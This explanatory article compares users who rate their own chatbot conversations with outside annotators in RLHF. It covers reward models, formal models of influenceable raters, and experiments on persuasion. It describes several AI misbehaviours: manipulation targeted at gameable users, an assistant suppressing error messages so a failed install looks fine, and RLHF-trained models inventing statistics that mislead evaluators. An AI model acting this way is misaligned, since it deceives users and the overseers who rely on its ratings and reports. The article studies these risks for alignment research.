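# Third-Party Annotators and Participant Raters of AI Conversations

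## Who rates an AI conversation, and how the rating becomes a training signal

Ratings shape much of a chatbot's manner. A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, then turns it into an assistant in a stage called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the model writes a reply, a rater scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their versions for general-purpose assistants in 2022.

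A participant rater is someone who rates a conversation they took part in, for instance by tapping a thumbs-up button. A third-party annotator is a person or machine that took no part in the conversation and rates it after reading it. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, call the two kinds of evaluation "first-party" and "third-party". A participant has been talking to the chatbot, sometimes for weeks, and their beliefs, mood and trust when they rate (the rater's state) are partly the result of those talks. An annotator has not been influenced by those talks, but has only the text to go on.

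### From a rating to a changed model

A training run needs scores for far more replies than people can read, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a rater would give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Paid labelers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on every pairwise comparison in each ranking, which meant six comparisons for four replies and 36 for nine.

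The reward model gives each reply a single number, r. The gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each reply a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a chance of about 73 percent, and a two-point lead about 88 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices the labelers made, which pushes the preferred reply's score up and the other's down. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The scores are used to predict a person's choice, and they measure quality only as far as that choice does. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked such predictions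 at Anthropic and found them very well calibrated when the model had trained on helpfulness comparisons alone. When it predicted a 75 percent chance that raters would prefer a reply, they picked that reply about 75 percent of the time.

In the last step the chatbot (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the chatbot toward whatever scored well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

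r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the chatbot in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger for replies that the starting model would rarely have written, because a reward model predicts ratings well only for replies similar to those people rated. For other replies, the score can rise even when people's ratings would not.

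Meta ran into this with its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions. The twelfth beat its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, an unusually high figure. But in the live test, engagement depth, meaning how much people used the chatbot if they used it at all, fell by 2.9 percent. The team has since treated a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

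Some methods don't use a reward model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots directly on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They chose an algorithm built for such labels because companies generally get users' ratings of single replies, not comparisons between two replies to the same message.

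### The unit that gets the rating

A turn is one message and its reply. An episode is the unit over which training adds up reward. In practice it is often shorter than a whole conversation, which would be the natural choice. Each InstructGPT episode was one prompt and one reply. Nie and colleagues worked with real multi-turn chats, but they froze the earlier part of each conversation and optimised only the final reply. They list better multi-turn training as an open problem. Episode length matters because training can credit a reply only with reward that arrives within the same episode.

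Transcripts, or conversation logs, differ in what they record. Assistants now call tools to search, book or run code, and the user often does not see those calls. In one of the settings that Williams and colleagues simulated, a booking fails and only the tool's output shows it. An annotator with the full transcript would see the failure, but a customer reading the chat window would know only what the chatbot said.

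### Four arrangements

Anthropic's 2022 data are the classic example of participants rating their own conversations. Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, most through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had them ask a model for help with any text-based task. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate set of chats, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

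Those workers were paid participants, but in 2025 and 2026 companies also draw on their actual customers. Williams and colleagues note that the data are free, that user satisfaction is good for business, and that the chatbot can adapt to individual tastes. But the signal is limited. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's assistant, which people attach to about one message in a thousand, often as a warm way to end the chat. Companies can also infer ratings from how people respond, without a button. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, converts working programmers' responses into reward for its coding model and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

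InstructGPT is the standard example of using paid annotators to read and compare model responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and many of the prompts they worked on came from customers using OpenAI's test interface. The contractors had to work out what each customer wanted and skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear. The researchers acknowledged that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so a labeler's reading of a request could differ from what the customer meant.

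Meta has recently collected ratings from both readers and participants. In what Nie and colleagues call static annotation, trained annotators read a finished conversation history and evaluate the last reply or replies. In interactive-chat annotation, similar annotators talk to the character themselves and rate after each turn. Both groups are paid, but only the static annotators are third parties, because they took no part in the conversation. The final reward model picked the preferred reply in 74.6 percent of the static comparisons and 65.0 percent of the interactive ones. The gap may arise because a participant's choice depends on things the text leaves out, or because the interactive task is harder or noisier, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

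In the third arrangement, a large language model, called an LLM judge, replaces the human reader. According to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues established that such judges are useful. They are now routine in testing. Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations from real traffic, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically.

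Developers also use LLM judges in training. They give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use its score as the reward. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this shift. Rubrics tend to miss important qualities and to count the same quality twice. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies in production-like conversations for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI did not specify whether people or a model did the scoring.

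In the fourth arrangement, a reward model trained on any of these ratings scores every later conversation. The model is formally an outside reader because it took no part in the chat, but it predicts the reaction of whoever supplied its training data. Han and colleagues' model predicted Love reactions. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in those reactions from live users. It also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because it had learned from users, who seldom send a Love reaction after being refused.

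Most current systems mix the four. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several questions behind ChatGPT's training reward, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Thumbs data were an additional signal in the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. Han and colleagues weighted their annotator-trained reward models at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and added the Love model at 0.1 or 0.3. Nie and colleagues made trained annotators their main source. They judged models of user signals unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, partly because people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on thumbs learns to score flattery highly. They kept two such models, one predicting thumbs-up and the other whether the user carries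 on chatting, to help choose which sample replies the chatbot should imitate.

### Guessing the user's satisfaction, or judging for oneself

An annotator's rating also depends on the instruction. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two contrasting prompts for LLM judges. For harmlessness, the judge must "use your overall judgement" and decide whether a reply is offensive, dangerous or careless. For Reddit answers, the judge must predict which of two would get more upvotes from readers. The judge gives its own judgement under the first prompt and estimated satisfaction, a guess at how other people feel, under the second.

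Human annotators are often asked to combine the user's point of view with their own judgement. InstructGPT's labelers had to infer what the customer intended, but also weigh truthfulness and possible harm, which the customer might not have cared about. Using one's own judgement can also mean applying a standard someone else wrote. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a prominent example. It sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, and the company uses it in training.

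Using third-party annotators instead of users' own ratings offers little protection against rewarding falsehoods if the annotators are told to estimate the user's satisfaction. When a user is delighted by a false reassurance, an annotator who estimates that satisfaction accurately will give the conversation a high score, and the chatbot will receive as much reward as it would from the user's own thumbs-up. An annotator who judges truthfulness will give it a lower score.

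The instruction also determines how researchers can check annotators' work. If annotators were asked to estimate the user's satisfaction, researchers can compare their ratings with what users reported, and any difference is an error. A difference isn't necessarily an error when annotators were asked for their own judgement, because the developer may be paying for a view that differs from the user's.

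### Measuring agreement

Studies that compare raters rely on a handful of statistics:

- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, either along a straight line (Pearson) or in rank order (Spearman).
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance.
- Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters.
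- Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it copes with missing ratings and with ordered scales, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

For the last three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correlation is less strict, since a rater who always scores one point lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with them.

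Correcting for chance lowers agreement figures substantially. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If each of two replies wins half the time, guessing alone would produce 50 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.45. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.26 on the same assumption.

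Noise of this size can hide real progress. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of reply pairs, then trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. The trained model matched a single annotator's label 59.0 percent of the time, the same as an untrained model. On unanimous pairs, it was right 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for the untrained model. Even unanimous labels can be wrong, because three outside annotators can all misread a request in the same way.

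### Moving the rater outside the conversation

When a company replaces its users' ratings with an outside annotator's, the ratings no longer come from someone whose state of mind the chatbot has been altering over many turns and perhaps many sessions. The annotator still reads text that may be persuasive and wrong, though. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if they "can be influenced to give positive feedback via harmful means", and an annotator could also meet that definition. The company also loses information, because the user knows what they wanted, how the exchange felt, and whether the advice had worked out a week later, and much of that never reaches the log.

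## Formal analysis: which incentives to influence the rater disappear and which remain

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the chance of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function stays the same throughout, which is reasonable when the score comes from a video game. But people who rate a chatbot can change their minds, possibly because of the chatbot itself.

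Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a changeable rater to the model and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. Applied to a chatbot, its parts are:

- S, the states, meaning the conversation so far.
- A, the actions, meaning the replies the chatbot could send.
- Θ, the states the rater could be in. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects a rating, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
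- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the chance that reply a moves the conversation from s to s′ and the rater from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a rater in state θ gives to that step.

Because T covers θ as well as s, a reply can earn reward either by pleasing the rater as they are or by changing them into someone who gives higher scores.

### Whose scores count

Training maximises a total over the H steps of an episode. If the rater changes along the way, the total depends on which version of the rater does the scoring. Write r(t; θ) for the score that a rater in state θ gives to step t. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and four of them matter most for the choice between participants and outsiders:

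| Objective | Total to maximise | Ratings that come close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t; θₜ) | The user rates every reply as it arrives, and training adds up the whole conversation |
| Final reward | Σ r(t; θ_H) | The user rates the whole conversation once it is over |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t; θ₀) | The developer records the user's preferences at the start and trains on them from then on |
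| Privileged reward | Σ r(t; θ*) | One chosen standard, θ*, applies to every step |

The matches in the last column are approximate, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because real ratings mix many people in many states.

To say that a chatbot influenced someone, one needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, which always does nothing, and look at how θ would have developed under it. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it leads to a different development of θ:

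P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_inaction), for every optimal π*

The definition is broad enough to include changes that are only side effects of earning reward, and it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. It also requires "doing nothing" to have a clear meaning, which is awkward for a chatbot whose job is to answer.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example of Carroll and colleagues concerns a man named Bob and an AI system that can do one of two things at each step. It can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores depend on his state:

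| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob rates each step in the state he is in when the step begins. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but influence earns more over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). So in any episode of three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob at once and keep him converted, even though he would have objected at the start.

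If Bob rates only at the end, the incentive to influence him is stronger. Once converted, he approves of everything, including the message that converted him, so influencing him yields 100H rather than 10H and is the better strategy even in a one-step episode. The system has produced Bob's hindsight, which undermines the usual argument for asking people at the end, that hindsight improves judgement.

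One could object that the scores are contrived, because if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first score should be far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect what he now values, and that this escalation would never end. Real-time reward therefore depends heavily on treating points from different versions of Bob as the same unit.

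Influencing the rater can increase total reward even when the rater's tastes stay the same. In another of their examples, a person in the original state gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. In the altered state, the same person gives 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone by the same margin in both states, but scores everything higher in the altered one. Over ten steps, the best policy under real-time reward therefore influences the person nine times and stops only on the last step, earning 185 points, compared with 50 for leaving the person alone. A user who rates everything higher after flattery has put them in a good mood would fit this description.

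Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for real-time reward. Their theorem covers cases with finitely many conversation states and policies, no randomness, and two rater states, the original θ_A and the altered θ_B, with no way back from θ_B. Let r̄ be a policy's average reward per step over an endless run, s_A the starting point, and s_B the point just after the influencing action. If some policy π satisfies

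r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π₀, s_A, θ_A) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over policies π₀ that never trigger the change, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the episode is long enough. Put in words, if the altered rater can be made to give more per step, in the long run, than the original rater ever would, then a long enough episode makes altering them optimal.

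The proof relies on converting the rater being a fixed loss. As the number of steps grows, the loss per step approaches zero, while the gain stays at least ε per step. The influencing policy therefore beats each policy that leaves the rater alone beyond some length, and since there are finitely many such policies, some length is enough for all of them. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because doing nothing makes him revert, but the same arithmetic applies.

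Short episodes rule out any scheme that needs more steps than the episode has, but they leave influence that is rewarded immediately. For example, a recommender system that serves clickbait gets the click at once, while the user loses trust later, so the damage shows up only over a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

### An outsider whose state never moves

Now suppose an annotator with a fixed θ rates Bob's log, scoring as Bob did in his natural state. Ten steps of conspiracy theories earn −1,000 and ten steps of doing nothing earn 100. Under this privileged-reward objective, the best policy is to leave Bob alone. Converting him no longer raises any score, because his opinion isn't part of the total.

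That result depends on the annotator having a sensible θ. An annotator who already believes the conspiracy theories would give the ten steps +1,000, and the best policy would be to convert every user.

Even a fixed and well-meaning rater can reward changes to the user. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. A rater who judges by that ambition rewards an assistant for pushing him into poetry. He then hates being a poet and would score each further step at −10. The assistant changed him because the change was part of what the rater wanted to see. Using a fixed outside rater therefore removes the reward for changing the rater, but not any reward for changing the user as a means to something else.

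### When reading changes the reader

No annotator is that steady. Carroll and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as a final-reward objective on a small scale. An annotator starts each reply in roughly the same state, the text changes that state as they read, and they score the reply from the state they end in. The model therefore still has an incentive to persuade the annotator within a reply, and flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information could all help it do so. Asking for a judgment can also shift the rater. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people form their preferences on the spot. In a well-known one, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, though the odds were identical.

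How much of the incentive returns depends on how the developer divides up the reading. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators start in Bob's natural state and that each conspiracy turn they read has a 20 percent chance of converting them for the rest of that log. After reading, they score as Bob does.

If one annotator gives the whole log a single rating, ten conspiracy turns convert that annotator with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The annotator approves of all ten turns if converted and condemns all ten otherwise, so the expected total is about 785. Conspiracy theories have a higher expected total than doing nothing in any log of four or more turns.

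If the annotator instead rates each turn, the early scores are mostly bad and still count. But the annotator's state carries over between turns, and the later scores improve. The expected total over ten turns is about 286, and influencing the annotator becomes worthwhile in conversations of eight or more turns.

When a new annotator rates each turn and reads only that turn, the influence of one turn can't affect the ratings of later ones. Each conspiracy turn has a 20 percent chance of persuading its annotator and receives an average reward of −60.

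| Who rates ten turns | Conspiracy theories throughout | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob, at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| Outsider whose state never moves | −1,000 | 100 |
| One annotator, one rating for the log | 785 | 100 |
| One annotator, turn by turn | 286 | 100 |
| Fresh annotator for each turn | −600 | 100 |

The improvement in the last row shrinks as fresh annotators read more of the earlier conversation, but a turn is often hard to judge without it. If each annotator first reads the conversation up to their turn, the annotator for turn seven has read as much conspiracy material as the single annotator had by then, and is as likely to have been persuaded. The expected total then returns to 286.

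Whoever does the rating, a developer can also shorten the horizon by crediting each reply only with its own score. The first conspiracy turn then earns −60, against 10 for doing nothing, so the best policy never starts the conspiracy. *MONA* (2025) builds a training method on this idea. It optimises one step at a time, and an overseer adds to each step's reward an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, so that the system can still do useful long-term work. Each step of a long plan then has to make sense to the overseer. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the designers wanted, and the stated aim is to replace hacking over many steps with hacking in a single step, which is easier to deal with. An annotator who can be won over by one persuasive paragraph is still a problem under this method.

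### What freezing the ratings changes

Developers usually leave the reward model unchanged while the chatbot trains. A frozen reward model has no beliefs for the chatbot to change, so freezing it might seem to remove the incentive to influence the rater.

It does end the live feedback loop. But the reward model learned from scores people gave after reading, so if persuasive text won them over, the reward model scores persuasive text highly. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) model a reader whose hidden mood or confidence shifts with each piece of text, and who gives feedback at chosen moments, whether once at the end or many times along the way. They prove that a policy's expected total reward stays the same if the reader's actual hidden state is replaced with its average given the visible text. A policy can therefore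 learn to exploit readers' moods from text and scores alone. In the example above, a reward model that learned the average whole-log rating would still give ten conspiracy turns a score of 785.

A frozen model also preserves the preferences raters had when the developer collected their ratings. If it is trained on the user's own early ratings, it amounts to the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who at first endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have started to question them. If the developer had recorded Bob's preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective would be to pull him back whenever he began to recover. They call this reward lock-in.

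Collecting new ratings doesn't necessarily help, since a locked-in user may repeat the preference that the chatbot gave them. Outside annotators have an advantage here because other experiences have shaped them between rounds, whereas participants have spent those months using the first version of the chatbot. Today, though, the annotators' experiences may well include using the same chatbot.

Repeated retraining can also make a system that seems to have a short horizon behave as if it had a long one. Carroll and colleagues show this for recommender systems that choose one item at a time by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how long the session will last. If the company repeatedly deploys the system, measures the results and updates the predictions, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that full long-horizon training would have found.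 The same would apply to a chatbot company that rewards single replies by whether the user was still a customer a month later. An annotator's verdict on a single reply includes no long-term measure unless the instructions ask for one.

### The chatbot meets its user but not its annotator

Everyone in the examples so far responds to influence in the same way. In practice, only a minority of people can be gamed, and a chatbot has far more information about its user than about the annotator who later reads the log.

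In an invented example, 2 percent of people are gameable. An honest reply gets 6 points from any rater, while a manipulative reply gets 10 from a gameable rater and 1 from anyone else. If g is the probability, given everything in the conversation, that the rater is gameable, a manipulative reply gets 10g + (1 − g) points on average. This exceeds 6 only when g is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

When the user is the rater, the conversation itself can raise g above that threshold. A user who writes that they have stopped trusting their family and now rely on the chatbot for every decision has given a strong hint that manipulation would work on them. If these hints were perfect, the best policy would be honest with 98 percent of users and manipulate the rest, for an average of 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × 10 = 6.08. Honesty with everyone averages 6, and manipulating everyone averages 1.18. Targeting raises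 the average by only 0.08, which makes it hard to spot there, but it gains 4 points in each conversation where it happens. Williams and colleagues report that chatbots learned this kind of targeting in simulated training.

Now suppose the company draws an annotator at random from the same population. The user's hints are still in the log, but they give no information about the annotator. For every conversation, including those with gameable users, g is 2 percent and a manipulative reply earns 1.18, so the model earns the most by being honest with every user. Manipulation would earn more only if it worked on more than half of all annotators.

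This is probably the strongest argument for outside annotators. It holds even though the annotators in the example are exactly as gullible as the users. The only difference is that the chatbot can no longer match the trick to the person.

The protection is limited against tricks that work on nearly everyone. For example, a confident false claim that few readers could check has a high g with any annotator. The protection also weakens if the chatbot can tell who will be reading. If all conversations about tax go to the same three specialists, their blind spots become predictable. A single LLM judge is the extreme case. It reads every log, so any trick that works on it works almost every time, and g for that trick is close to 1. A panel of different judges would restore some of the uncertainty.

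*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a developer trains a reward model on comparisons from many annotators without recording who made each one, the standard method combines their views by Borda count. This voting rule ranks an option by how often voters place it above the alternatives, so it ignores how strongly they prefer it. Two percent of annotators who adore a manipulative reply therefore can't outvote the others, but neither can a small group whom a reply would badly hurt.

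### Estimating satisfaction brings the user back in

An outside annotator who estimates the user's satisfaction offers little protection against any of these incentives. This is an inference from the definitions above, not a theorem of Carroll and colleagues.

Let the annotator's estimate of step t be r̂(t), and suppose the annotator is accurate, so that r̂(t) = r(t; θₜ), where θₜ is the user's state at that moment. The total over the episode is then

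Σ r̂(t) = Σ r(t; θₜ),

which is the real-time objective again, with the user's altered state back inside it. If the annotator estimates how the user felt about the whole conversation afterwards, the total is the final-reward objective. An accurate reader of Bob's log notes that he hated the first message and loved the next nine, and awards 800 points. The best policy is the same one as if Bob had pressed the buttons himself. Targeting returns too. An accurate estimate of a gameable user's delight is 10, so the chatbot again gains by manipulating that user and no one else. The more skilled the annotator is at this task, the more faithfully the incentive comes back.

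A chatbot can influence a third-party annotator through the user's replies. A user whom the chatbot has changed thanks it more and objects less, and the annotator reads those replies as evidence that the conversation went well. Carroll and colleagues note that an incentive to influence the annotator may therefore become an incentive to influence the user.

Instructions often combine the two aims, as InstructGPT's did. Suppose the annotator's score gives weight w to Bob's estimated satisfaction and 1 − w to the annotator's own fixed judgement, which matches Bob's natural state. Each conspiracy turn after the first earns 100w − 100(1 − w), or 200w − 100. That beats the 10 points for doing nothing when w is above 0.55 and the conversation is long enough. Below that weight, the best policy is to leave Bob alone. Giving moderate weight to the user's satisfaction is therefore safe in this example,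 though the threshold depends entirely on the payoffs.

Setting w to zero can also penalise influence that is good for the user. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired (−100). Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges (+100) and would want them even on days when she is tired. An annotator who ignores Diana's altered state will penalise the trainer, just as an annotator who ignores Bob's altered state penalises the conspiracy theories. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, someone has to judge that Diana's change was good for her and that Bob's wasn't.

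Teaching, therapy and coaching all depend on changing people in ways they may welcome only later. An annotator with a fixed standard can approve such changes only if the standard already includes them, and the person who changed is often the best judge of whether the change was worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues tried an objective that avoids choosing whose standard to use. It permits only policies that every reachable version of the person scores at least as high as inaction. For both Bob and Diana, the only policy it permits is doing nothing.

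### What each rater can see

All of these arguments concern a rater whose state moves. A different problem remains even if it never does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater with fixed preferences and no changing moods who sees only part of what the system did. Such a rater scores what they believe happened. If G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, o(s) is what the rater sees of it, and B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to events s′ after seeing o, then training maximises

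G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′).

Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system increases the rater's overestimate of its work, and so looks better. In overjustification, the system reduces the rater's underestimate but does worse work as a result, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving last week's effort and leaves no time to plan the next week. The paper proves that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and training produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with one that is.

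In the worked example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees the log of the commands' output. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, which makes a failed installation look the same in the log as one it never attempted. If the rater isn't suspicious enough when the log shows no output, hiding errors becomes the highest-rated policy. When the simulated rater put the probability of a hidden failure at one half, standard training produced an assistant that hid errors, and the rater overestimated its work by 1.5 points on average.

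Building the rater's beliefs into the training calculation gave the best policy in three of four such tests. It failed in the case just described because a successful installation looks the same with or without the suppressing instruction, so no amount of feedback could reveal a difference in how the rater would value the two.

Participants and annotators have different blind spots:

| Rater | Tool calls and errors | What the user wanted and felt | How things turned out |
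|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Usually hidden | Known directly | Known, if the rating comes late enough |
| Annotator with the chat text only | Hidden | Only what the user wrote | Unknown |
| Annotator with the full transcript | Visible | Only what the user wrote | Unknown |

An annotator who has only the chat text is in the weakest position, since they lack the participant's knowledge and can't see what the system did outside the chat. The full transcript exposes a failure like the one in the booking simulations of Williams and colleagues, but only if someone reads the line that contains it. Lang and colleagues point out that real logs can run to thousands of lines and that evaluating everything a system did takes more and more time, so an annotator with full access may still see only part of the log.

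Participants learn over time what they could not see when the conversation ended. Right after the booking conversation, a customer would have rated the chatbot well, believing it had booked a ticket. If asked at the airport, the same customer would know that the ticket did not exist.

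## Experiments on what reading conversations does to a rater

The worked example of annotators reading Bob's log used an invented 20 percent chance that each conspiracy message would convert its reader. Since 2024, several groups have measured how much text from a language model changes its readers' views, although most studied survey participants rather than annotators.

### Paid evaluators and wrong answers

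Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to show, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at persuading outside readers without making it better at its task. Earlier researchers had told models to deceive or trained them on rewards designed to be hacked. Wen and colleagues used standard kinds of reward and compared the same model before and after training.

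The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between the correct answer to a question about it and the most popular wrong answer, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. A "task-specific" reward model learned from people who had judged similar answers and arguments with no time limit. A "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot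 had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. Passing both tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

For the evaluation, Wen and colleagues used third-party annotators who relied on their own judgement. They hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the annotators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none saw the same question twice. Correct verdicts paid more, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task.

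| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in overall approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

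The model's actual correctness barely changed. In the first column, evaluators were wrong more often than chance, so the trained model was leading them to the wrong answer.

Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since the freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

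The evaluators' comments show how training changed the model's answers. The untrained model also invented evidence, but its inventions were often irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and invented statistics that sounded authoritative. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests, and wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator had written. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it misled evaluators far less often. They therefore blame flaws in the human-derived reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

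The general reward came from participants, because Chatbot Arena users rate replies to their own prompts. The model trained on those ratings then misled freelancers who had written no prompts. What persuades participants seems to persuade outside readers too, at least for arguments about a reading passage, and replacing users with outside readers would not have revealed that the model was misleading.

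These findings are limited because the models were small (7 billion parameters) and the evaluators judged single answers, not conversations, under time limits. The programming reward was also based on a guess about how evaluators behave, not learned from them. A year later, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported the same pattern for assistants in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of replies received the evaluator's top mark, an increase of 48 percent, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague "weasel words" and paltering (misleading with true statements) all became more common.

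### Reading a reply and talking through one's own conflict

Unlike questions about a passage, conversations about personal matters usually have no right answer, and the danger there is that a rater will be too pleased to hear agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on this with 2,405 people in the United States, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Participants only read in two of the experiments and chatted in the other.

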